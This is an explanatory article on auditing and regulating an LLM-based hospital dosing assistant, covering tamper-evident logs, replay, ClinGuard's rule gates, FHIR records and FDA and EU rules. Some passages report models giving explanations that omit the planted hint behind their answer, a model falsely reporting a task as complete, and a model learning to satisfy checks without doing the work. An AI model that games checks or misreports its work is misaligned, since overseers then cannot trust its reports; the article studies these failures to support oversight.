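Finally, the reviewer needs a list of everything the vendor assumes to be trustworthy, such as the user's message, the tool descriptions and the hospital's notes. For the dosing assistant, the reviewer also needs to know whether any text the model writes can reach the doctor or the pharmacist, because an attacker may then be able to cause harm through that text without using a tool.

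## Recording and auditing each decision

Tests before launch can't cover everything that doctors will type, so a hospital also needs an audit log, a record of each request that nobody can change unnoticed. A closed tool list makes this log much easier to use. To find out how often a free-text chatbot recommended enoxaparin, an auditor has to read its replies or have a second model classify them. The dosing assistant's decisions are named events such as `dose_lookup(enoxaparin_prevention)`, which a database query can count, search and compare with policy. For example, no dose lookup should run for a patient on dialysis, and an auditor can check this in seconds.

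### One record in full

Xu and colleagues would log the user, fingerprints of the input data, the versions of skills and rules, outputs, guardrail events, the clinician's actions, times and later outcomes. A wrapper should also log the permitted set and every rejected attempt. This is an invented record for the 78-year-old woman:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and time | No. 20417, 09:14:31 |
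| User | Ward doctor, staff number 4821 |
| Patient | Chart 90317, taken from the session |
| Message | "enox to prevent clots, her kidneys are bad, what dose?" |
| Input fingerprint | 7c1e…04ab, calculated from the full prompt |
| Model | Name, exact version, service and settings |
| Chart values | Age 78, female, 60 kg, creatinine 1.6 mg/dL at 06:10, no dialysis |
| Permitted set | 400 dose lookups, `fetch_creatinine`, `refer_to_pharmacist`, "none of these" |
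| Rejected attempts | One: the text ended before the closing bracket and failed the schema check |
| Chosen call | `dose_lookup(drug = "enoxaparin_prevention")` |
| Versions | Wrapper 2.3, `compute_clearance` 1.0, `dose_lookup` 1.4, drug list 12, dose table 7, reply template 3 |
| Result | Clearance 27.4 mL/min, row "under 30", 30 mg once a day |
| Text shown | "Enoxaparin to prevent clots: 30 mg once a day. Creatinine clearance 27 mL/min, from a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL at 06:10 today." |
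| Clinician's action | Ordered 30 mg once a day at 09:16 |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. An auditor can use the hash to check that a stored prompt is the original, but can't recover the prompt from it, so the hospital has to keep the prompt as well.

The log needs its own copy of the chart values used in each decision, because the laboratory may later correct a result such as creatinine. It also needs to list the actions the model was allowed to choose from, so that an auditor can investigate a poor choice. For example, if the doctor mentions falling platelets and the model looks up a dose, the auditor needs to know whether `refer_to_pharmacist` was available at that moment.

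The doctor's order comes two minutes after the dose, and nobody may edit an earlier entry, so the wrapper records the order as a second entry with the same request number. The messages and chart values in the log are patient data, so the log needs the same access controls as the chart.

### Three kinds of replay

A vendor's promise to "replay" any decision could mean rerunning the tools, rerunning the model or reconstructing why the model made its choice.

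When the auditor reruns the logged versions of the tools on the logged call and chart values, they return exactly the same results, 27.4 mL/min and 30 mg. This works only if the hospital keeps every old version of the code and tables. The same method can test a change before it goes live. For example, a pharmacist can run last year's calls through a new dose table and review every dose that differs.

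Sending the saved prompt to the model again may return a different call because of sampling and rounding. In Suzuki's test of commercial models, the evidence cited for an answer varied more than the answer itself. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its answer on 11 of 70 prompts and cited different passages on 23. With the models' reasoning turned down, changed answers became more common in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it.

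Suppose the auditor reruns the doctor's message and the model picks the treatment entry this time. The model's choice for this message is unstable, but the log isn't wrong. Fifty reruns would give a rough estimate of how often the model picks each entry.

The log contains the message, the options and the model's choice, but not the calculations inside the model that produced the choice, so no one can reconstruct from it why the model chose "prevention".

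### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

A hospital that uses a hosted model can rerun a given version only while the supplier offers it. Suzuki points out that suppliers retire versions on a few months' notice, while medical device records may have to last ten years or more. Once a version is retired, the stored outputs are the only evidence of what the model did. The hospital can still rerun the tools if it has its own copies.

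A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, as Gemini 3.8 Flash's did overnight in Suzuki's test. The probability that two outputs for the same prompt differed was up to 0.09 within a day and up to 0.52 between days. Suzuki could not determine the cause from outside the system.

To detect such changes, the hospital can send the model a fixed set of test requests every day and compare the answers with their usual range. The comparison has to be statistical, because a single different answer may be ordinary variation. The log should also name the service used, because the same model's answers can vary more through one service than through another, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did.

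A hospital that runs an open model on its own systems can archive the weights, drivers and software along with the log. It must also archive the settings, because even Suzuki's reproducible pipeline depended on them. When Suzuki lowered the limit on how much text the software processes at once and ran eight requests together, 122 of 776 outputs changed in one run and 114 in another. Even with a complete archive, the hardware will eventually be unavailable. Self-hosting makes most sense if the hospital expects to need to reproduce individual choices. Otherwise, it may reasonably prefer a hosted model that makes fewer errors.

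### Whether a model's stated reasons explain its choice

Many models can write out their reasoning before they choose, and the wrapper could log that text. It would help an auditor only if the stated reasons were faithful, meaning that they reflect what determined the output.

The clearest evidence against relying on models' explanations comes from planted hints. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each question included a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The hint caused most of the wrong answers, so an explanation that omitted it left out the main cause.

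Deletion tests are harder to interpret. Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote a passage from the question for each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one passage at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. In September, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six models and 150 exam questions, reported in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. Deleting a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Correct answers changed less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%), and changes were also less common when a model answered consistently.

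Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach an answer by a shortcut and justify it afterwards. They may be right, but exam questions usually contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who used all of them would still give the same answer with one missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. An inconsistent model's answer may also change by chance after a deletion, which could make the model look more faithful than it is. In their worked example, Bolla and colleagues count the concept of DiGeorge syndrome as a real cause, although the question as printed doesn't mention it.

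Other evidence favours stated reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer a related question. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, seeing the explanation improved predictions by 11% to 37% on the study's own scale, but 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, finds reasoning models more faithful than others but far from perfect. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Picking a drug entry from one short sentence takes little reasoning, so the stated reason is probably less reliable there than in a long calculation.

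Reading an explanation more carefully can't show whether it caused the answer. As *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argued in October, a checklist can verify only what an explanation contains. To test whether it caused the answer, an auditor has to change the input and observe the output. For the dosing assistant, the auditor could delete "to prevent clots" from the message, run both versions 50 times and compare the choices. This measures what the model responds to in general, without relying on its explanations, but it can't show what happened in one past run.

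Researchers are also starting to study what happens inside models. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), also from October, reports that the decision to call a tool comes from a compact pattern of internal activity that is similar across tools and subjects. The surrounding prompt makes a call more likely, and the content of the request can suppress it. The paper explains whether a model calls a tool, but not which tool or drug it picks. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

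A hospital can still save the model's reasoning, because it may give an auditor a lead to check. The log should mark the reasoning as unverified and keep it separate from the facts that code recorded.

### ClinGuard

In October, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, described a system from Duke University that combines rule-based checks with a protected log. It coordinates care, for example when a patient moves from hospital to a nursing facility. A language model proposes a step, and fixed code passes the proposal through five gates in order:

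1. Does the system have permission to do this for this patient?
2. Does every claim point to a source?
3. Does the step meet the institution's rules and prerequisites?
4. Is the proposal complete and consistent?
5. How risky is it, and which person is responsible?

The code stops at the first gate that the proposal fails. It can approve the proposal, return it for revision, or veto it and escalate to a person. For example, if the model proposes sending a referral without a required screening form, the code returns the proposal for revision and names the missing form.

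Each log entry contains hashes of the data the system used, the proposal, the verdict and the action, along with the versions of the rules. It also contains the hash of the entry before it, which links the entries in a chain:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

Each entry stores the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But a person with full access could delete the last ten entries and leave a valid chain, or rebuild the whole chain along with the software that checks it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to send the newest hash regularly to an outside party, use storage that can't be overwritten, and keep a read-only copy for oversight. Verifying 100,000 entries took 0.66 seconds.

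To test the gates, the team used 300 proposals written by GPT-5.4 mini, 200 from synthetic patient records and 100 from real, de-identified ones. They made five altered versions of each proposal, each with a different fault: a missing prerequisite, a citation of an invented policy, a skipped checkpoint, outdated patient data, or a half-finished task reported as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the right check fired on the altered version and not on the original.

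| Fault | Synthetic records | Real records |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Invented policy | 99.0% | 100% |
| Skipped checkpoint | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated patient data | 100% | 100% |
| False report of completion | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

The figures for missing prerequisites are low mainly because every original already lacked a required form, so the check often fired on both versions. The fault still turned a request for revision into a hard block in more than 90% of cases.

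ClinGuard approved no proposals during the evaluation. In a separate load test, all 674 proposals ended in a veto or an escalation, partly because forms, insurance records and contact details were missing from the data. The results therefore show that the checks detect the faults they were written for, but not how often ClinGuard would block a good proposal. Wu and colleagues state that they derived the faults from the gates' own rules instead of real incidents, and that they used one model, one workstation and no live patients. The component that would write to a commercial record system doesn't exist yet. A trial at Duke is planned. Three members of the team have applied for a patent on the system.

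ClinGuard authorises nothing if it can't write to its log. This prevents unrecorded actions, but a fault in the log also stops the work. The dosing assistant could follow the same rule if doctors have another way to look up a dose.

Each ClinGuard record also lists the options considered and a reason code for each one rejected, so auditors can see why the system chose one option over another. A code is reliable when it comes from a rule, but a code supplied by the model is another stated reason and may not be the real one.

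### FHIR's AuditEvent and Provenance records

A hospital can take part of its record format from FHIR, which has two relevant kinds of record. *Resource AuditEvent*, by HL7, which publishes FHIR, defines a record of who did what, where, when and why. It is meant for security and records staff, and servers generally don't allow updates or deletions. Every system that takes part in an event should write its own AuditEvent. If the wrapper logs a creatinine request and the laboratory system has no matching entry, something is wrong with one of the two systems.

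A Provenance record describes how a piece of health data came to exist. In HL7's draft of the next FHIR version, Provenance covers the creation and updating of data, and AuditEvent covers its use and all other activity. The dosing assistant creates AuditEvents when it reads a creatinine result and displays a dose. If it also drafted an order, the order could have a Provenance record.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* guide requires the label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") on any data that AI has influenced. The label doesn't indicate how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. An optional Provenance record can list the AI system, its prompt, the data it received and the person who checked the output, but a missing record doesn't mean that no AI was involved. In August 2026, Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* reported that the mostly unpaid team behind the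 guide was still working towards its first trial-use publication.

The label can also be lost in ordinary use. If a doctor reads "30 mg" in the assistant and types the order into another program, that program will have no record that AI was involved. Connecting the order to the assistant would then require the wrapper's log, for instance by matching the order to doses shown for the same patient in the previous hour.

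Neither kind of record has a dedicated field for the permitted set or rejected attempts. A developer could add them to an AuditEvent as extra named values, but another hospital's software couldn't interpret those values. It is simpler to keep the full record in the wrapper's log and put that record's request number in the AuditEvent.

### What auditors can compute

An auditor can calculate three basic rates from the log, but a change in any of them can be good or bad news:

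| Rate | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected calls, as a share of all calls | A new model formats calls differently, a list lacks an entry, or someone is attacking the system | The model has improved, or someone has loosened a check |
| Referrals, as a share of requests | Patients are more complex, or the model avoids choices it could make | The lists cover more cases, or the model misses referrals |
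| Overrides, as a share of doses shown | The doses are wrong more often, or the dose table is out of date | The doses are better, or doctors have stopped checking them |

An override here means the doctor ordered something other than the dose on the screen. Xu and colleagues would let repeated overrides trigger an alert, a restriction or a new validation. ClinGuard's design also includes an alarm for when the code approves every proposal and the rules haven't changed recently. People must then investigate, because the model may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly.

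Suppose the assistant referred 80 of 1,000 requests in the month before a model update and 50 of 1,000 in the month after. The standard test for two proportions divides the difference by its expected random variation:

z = (0.080 − 0.050) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × 2/1,000) ≈ 2.7

If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The update is a likely cause, but the mix of patients may also have changed. A more direct test is to run the previous month's saved messages through the new model before switching and have a pharmacist review every decision that differs.

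Slow changes are easier to miss. ClinGuard is designed to track them with a cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from the usual level. For a falling referral rate:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + b − x(t) − k)

Here b is the usual rate, x(t) is this week's rate and k is a margin for ordinary variation. If the usual rate is 8%, the margin is 1 point and the weekly rate stays at 6%, S grows by 1 point a week. An alarm set at 4 points would go off after four weeks, even though a 2-point drop in any single week would not look alarming.

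### What a clean log can hide

A log records only what happened, so the hardest errors to find are calls that the model should have made but didn't. For example, if the model responds to the doctor's message about falling platelets by only looking up the dose, the log shows a valid call, no rejected attempts, a correct dose and a doctor who ordered it. The request would look successful on every rate in the table above.

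Such omissions are common when models work with tools. *From Evidence to Action* (October 2026) tested ten combinations of models and surrounding software on simulated tasks. The models were good at judging a proposed action, but when they did the work themselves, they often failed by investigating too little or acting too soon. Some went ahead even when the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence. The models reacted more to a requester's contradictory claim than to missing evidence.

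Code can find a missing event only if someone has defined when to expect it. ClinGuard's example rule for nursing home referrals alerts a case manager if the facility hasn't acknowledged a packet within four hours. Its checks could catch false reports of completion because the required steps were known in advance. For the dosing assistant, a nightly program could list every patient whose platelet count had halved and who received an enoxaparin dose without a referral. It could also search the stored messages for "platelets" or "bleeding", which would be impossible if the hospital had kept only their hashes.

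Nobody can write such a rule for every omission, so auditors should also look up the assistant's records for patients who bled, developed a clot or needed a drug to reverse the anticoagulant. Pharmacists' corrections are another source of cases, since some will concern doses that the assistant displayed.

A pharmacist should also check a random sample of normal-looking requests against the patients' charts. A hospital that reviews only rejected calls and overrides will not see cases where the model missed a needed referral in a request that looked normal. If the model does this in 1% of normal-looking requests, then by the rule of three, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

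## Medical device review and the UpDoc insulin software

An audit log lets a hospital check software it already uses. If the software counts as a medical device, its maker usually needs a regulator's permission before any hospital can use it.

The nearest public example to the dosing assistant is UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared version 1.0 on 23 December 2025 (K253281). In June 2026 the company, also called UpDoc, announced it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. The FDA's documents on the clearance describe a conversation service and a fixed dosing calculation but do not mention a language model.

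### What the FDA cleared

UpDoc went through 510(k) review, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes as the pathway for moderate-risk devices. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. UpDoc's maker compared it with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that takes glucose readings from a keypad or a linked meter. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose", and the review took 85 days.

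The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists three components of the UpDoc software. Clinicians use a web portal to set each patient's treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the glucose targets and the response to symptoms. Patients use a phone app to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took, by typing or in conversation. The third component, a cloud application, calculates the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings. It contains a Conversation Service (the "UpDoc Agent") and a separate Clinical Service. The Clinical Service presumably does the calculation, but the FDA attributes it only to the cloud application as a whole.

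The app is available only on prescription. It is intended for adults with type 2 diabetes and the trained clinicians who treat them. The FDA's summary rules out its use for type 1 diabetes.

The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes the rules in more detail. The clinician chooses from 14 insulin products. Unless the clinician sets another limit, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%. UpDoc can increase the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, while d-Nav can increase it at most weekly. UpDoc can decrease the dose daily, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

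The 20% limit applies to each step. Five 20% increases, three days apart, would raise a 20-unit dose to 20 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 50 units in 15 days. Most treatment plans would raise it more slowly, but only the clinician's maximum dose limits the total increase.

The software handles symptoms much like a wrapper that rejects by default. If a patient reports a symptom named in the treatment plan, the software follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or locking the app. For any other symptom, it always locks the app and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

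### The tests and their results

The FDA marked clinical studies "not applicable" for UpDoc's clearance, and the company confirms that it did no clinical testing. It tested the software, its cybersecurity, and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely.

The FDA concluded from the test results that users could carry out all critical tasks without errors that would compromise safety. It also found the software documentation sufficient for a product whose dosing advice could harm patients. The public summary omits the number of participants and the error rates, so an outsider can't judge how demanding the tests were.

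The most important missing figure is how often the Conversation Service records a spoken value correctly. Suppose a treatment plan raises the dose by 10% when the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL. A patient's readings of 120, 125 and 115 average 120, so the dose should stay at 20 units. If the service records "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes 132 and the dose rises to 22 units. The calculation is correct for the numbers it received, and the increase is within the 20% limit.

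The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes that the company may make later without a new submission. The FDA's summary gives the number of categories of change as six but lists five, as does the company's. The five listed cover default settings, new insulin products, dosing features, the user interface and new ways of entering data. Each change must pass all automated tests and keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic". Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

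The dosing rules are deterministic but can still change over time. The plan allows new features such as carbohydrate counting and sliding scales, which set a dose according to the current glucose reading.

None of the categories mentions replacing or updating a language model. Under the clearance letter, a change outside the plan requires a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The public documents don't indicate whether a new model version would meet that test.

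### How the company describes the same product

In its press release, UpDoc (2026) claims more functions than the FDA's documents describe. In its example, the platform detects that a patient's glucose is drifting, adjusts the insulin within limits a physician approved, triggers a follow-up test and documents everything in the health record. The FDA's documents cover the insulin adjustment but don't mention ordering tests or writing to the health record. Those functions may fall outside device regulation, or the company may have added them later.

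When the release came out, Innolitics could not tell whether the release referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe treats the cleared insulin software as the product in the announcement, as does Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). Digital Health Insights reports that UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, rejects the label "AI doctor" and says that the physician writes the plan and the software carries it out.

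Other evidence also suggests that UpDoc uses language models. Innolitics cites a January 2024 news report that the company's technology used several, including GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. One of UpDoc's patents describes a language model that collects glucose readings and medication logs in conversation, and a separate algorithm that then calculates the dose. But a patent doesn't prove how the cleared product works, and the company may have changed models since 2024.

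The company's statement is hard to reconcile with the US government's. After the August discussion paper, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. The company and the government may define such devices differently. In a 2024 briefing document, the FDA used "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative models are integral, and it may not apply the term to a product whose model only collects data. The version the FDA reviewed may also have contained no language model. The public record doesn't show whether either explanation is correct.

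### The 2023 trial of a voice assistant

The press release also refers to a "landmark clinical trial" led by the company's founders. This was a small Stanford study of an earlier voice assistant. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the assistant or to standard care. Patients with the assistant reached their optimal insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care. They took their insulin as prescribed 83% of the time, compared with 50%. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that 81.3% of patients with the assistant and 25.0% of those with standard care achieved glucose control, which would be 13 and 4 patients in groups of 16.

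These large differences suggest that frequent small adjustments between appointments help patients. But the trial was too small to show that the assistant was safe. Even if none of 16 users had suffered severe low blood sugar, the true rate could have been as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

The trial almost certainly did not test a large language model. Innolitics dates the trial to March 2021 through December 2022, and UpDoc's first public claims about language models to January 2024. The published abstract describes only "voice-based conversational AI". The trial is therefore evidence for the treatment method, but not for the conversational software UpDoc now sells.

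### How closely UpDoc matches a wrapper

The FDA's documents establish some features of the dosing assistant's design but not others:

| Feature of the dosing assistant | What the public record shows for UpDoc |
|---|---|
| Code calculates the dose | Yes, from the clinician's settings |
| The drug comes from a closed list | Yes, but the clinician picks it in advance |
| Unlisted cases stop by default | Yes, for symptoms that the plan doesn't name |
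| A model chooses among approved tools | Not stated |
| Code checks the model's output against a schema | Not stated |
| A fixed template words the reply | Not stated |
| The log contains the model's version, its input and rejected attempts | Not stated; the software keeps dated histories of instructions, glucose, doses, meals, symptoms and changes to the plan |

UpDoc matches the part of the design in which fixed code makes the clinical calculation, but nothing in the record shows that a model selects tools. If the product works as the patent describes, the model mainly turns a conversation into values such as "glucose 115" and "no symptoms", which is closer to filling in a tool's arguments than to selecting the tool.

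With UpDoc, a clinician has already chosen the drug and the rule, so the model can't make a mistake like confusing clot prevention with clot treatment, which is a risk with the dosing assistant. But the model still has to capture numbers and symptoms that no list can fully check. If a patient mentions feeling shaky before breakfast and the model records no symptoms, the lock never activates. Innolitics likewise identifies the main risk as the model extracting the wrong facts or sending them to the wrong place.

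Patients can receive their new instructions through the UpDoc Agent, and the wording of those instructions matters too. The FDA doesn't say in its documents whether a language model phrases them or whether code checks the text.

Steptoe describes the dosing logic as locked down and expects later companies to let the model make more of the decision. UpDoc may do so itself. In September, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M* (Pennic, 2026) reported that a US research agency had chosen the company to build an autonomous AI agent for heart failure and obtain FDA authorisation for it.

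### When decision support is not a device

The dosing assistant may not need clearance at all. US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
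4. The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

UpDoc can't use this exclusion because it gives instructions to patients. The dosing assistant advises doctors, so the fourth condition matters most for its design.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies these conditions, which are also the basis of the prompt that Weissman and colleagues tested. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces the professional's judgement, and whether the professional can check the reasons for its output. To make that possible, the guidance recommends describing the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language, and pointing out missing data.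 The January revision is also more permissive towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

A named tool with visible inputs probably meets the fourth condition better than free text does. The assistant shows the dose, the clearance, and the creatinine with its date. If it also showed the patient's age and weight, the name of the formula, and the row of the dose table, the doctor could repeat the calculation in a minute. The displayed inputs are the ones the code used, whereas a model's written explanation can look equally clear but may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

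The doctor can review the calculation more easily than the model's choice of tool. The screen shows the chosen entry but doesn't indicate whether the model missed a referral. The assistant could make the choice easier to review by displaying the doctor's message next to the result and highlighting any words the chosen call didn't use.

The argument for the exclusion is weaker in an emergency, because a clinician treating a cardiac arrest doesn't have time to check a formula, however clearly the software displays it. Showing the inputs also doesn't establish that the software meets the other three conditions. A hospital or vendor should ask the FDA before relying on the exclusion, particularly for a drug as dangerous as an anticoagulant.

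### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The agency stresses on its page for the paper that it is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

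The paper rates the risk of a software function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without directing the user, for example a score for future heart disease.
2. It directs the user towards an action, such as going to the emergency department.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is the harm, from limited to severe, that could result from relying on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is high risk, even though both are only information. The level of evidence depends on a function's position on the two axes, not on whether it contains a language model.

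By this scheme, the dosing assistant directs an action with potentially severe consequences. A wrapper can fix the software's position on the first axis, because an assistant without a `place_order` tool can't place orders. It can't change the position on the second axis, because a double dose of enoxaparin is equally dangerous whether or not it came from an approved list. UpDoc could rate higher still. The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

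#### Competency testing

The FDA compares its approach to testing with the way doctors qualify without being examined on every possible case. Because nobody can test every possible conversation with a language model, the paper proposes standard benchmarks, followed by checks in more realistic settings.

According to Innolitics, the benchmarks have ten elements. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended purpose and handling uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, working with numbers and communication. Two test whether results hold up across repeated runs, rephrased questions and different groups of patients. The last element applies to agents and includes recognising tool errors and stopping for a person before an irreversible action.

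The numerical element includes calculating doses from weight and kidney function, converting units and handling implausible values. In the dosing assistant, code does all of this, but the model still has to recognise when a patient needs a referral. The FDA counts both missed and unnecessary referrals as errors, since sending every patient to the emergency department also does harm.

After the benchmarks, a device would go through what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. A company might run the device on past cases, run it alongside normal care with its output hidden, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers, or carry out a prospective study, which not every device would need. In each case the company would test the finished product, which includes the wrapper as well as the language model.

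Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that new names may confuse people. Lenz also points out that pass marks should come from a product's design requirements, but that the paper doesn't discuss how to write them for software whose output varies. A wrapper makes part of this easier because a developer can state exactly which calls the software may run. The developer still has to decide how often the model may choose wrongly among them.

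The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real output and watching for gradual changes in performance. The agency already runs a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the pilot collect real-world data while exempt from the usual premarket requirements.

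#### Foundation model files and agents

Many device makers build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company, and may know little about how that company trained it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and any commitment to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to this file in its own submission, with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

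Such a file would help a hospital or vendor prepare for changes in a hosted model, but only if the model's developer keeps its promise to announce them. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information and asks what would make the files useful. It also asks how device makers should detect and respond to updates that a model developer makes on its own schedule.

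Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA proposes no separate framework for AI agents but recognises that they may bring new risks. The agency asks whether software that plans several steps, uses external tools and leaves fewer chances for human review needs extra testing or oversight. A wrapper directly addresses the use of tools, but it addresses planning only if code also controls the order of steps.

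Covington also notes that the paper doesn't explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the two axes relate to the existing three classes of device. Covington warns that formal policy could take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

### Competing responses

The paper had drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice by the deadline of 19 October 2026, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

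The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It argues that without these, two companies could describe similar products differently. It also warns against sharp boundaries, where a small difference in wording could lead to a much heavier burden, and against treating every function for patients as riskier.

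The Chamber objects most strongly to general "competency" and would instead have companies test the specific tasks that a product performs and report where it works reliably and where it doesn't. This would suit a wrapper well, because a closed tool list already defines most of the tasks. Innolitics prefers the FDA's approach and likes the idea of common benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products. The two kinds of test can complement each other. A common benchmark might show that a model reads abbreviations badly, but only a test on the hospital's own requests would show how often the model picks the wrong enoxaparin entry.

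People also disagree about moving evidence collection from before launch to after it. Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, strongly favours the change because it would cut costs and catch failures that no early study could predict. Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through, since the agency has been reluctant to act on similar offers in the past. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring but considered current standards too loose.

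The dosing assistant needs monitoring after launch, but this can't replace testing beforehand. A monthly review of a sample might find a doubled dose only after several patients had received one, whereas a trial run with hidden output puts no patient at risk.

### European rules

The European Union has no direct equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support that a professional can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the lower of two middle classes. It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An overdose of enoxaparin can cause fatal bleeding, so a dosing assistant could well fall into one of the two higher classes. All three classes require assessment by an independent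 organisation called a notified body.

That assessment also brings the software under the EU's AI Act, which treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

From then on, a high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it performs. The maker and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and other laws may require longer. The Act doesn't specify which fields a medical device must log. The record described in the previous section, with its permitted set, rejected attempts and versions, would probably exceed the minimum.

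The Act also requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, and they must remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. A confirmation button alone is a weak way to meet this requirement, and it would be better to show the doctor the inputs and have them choose the indication.
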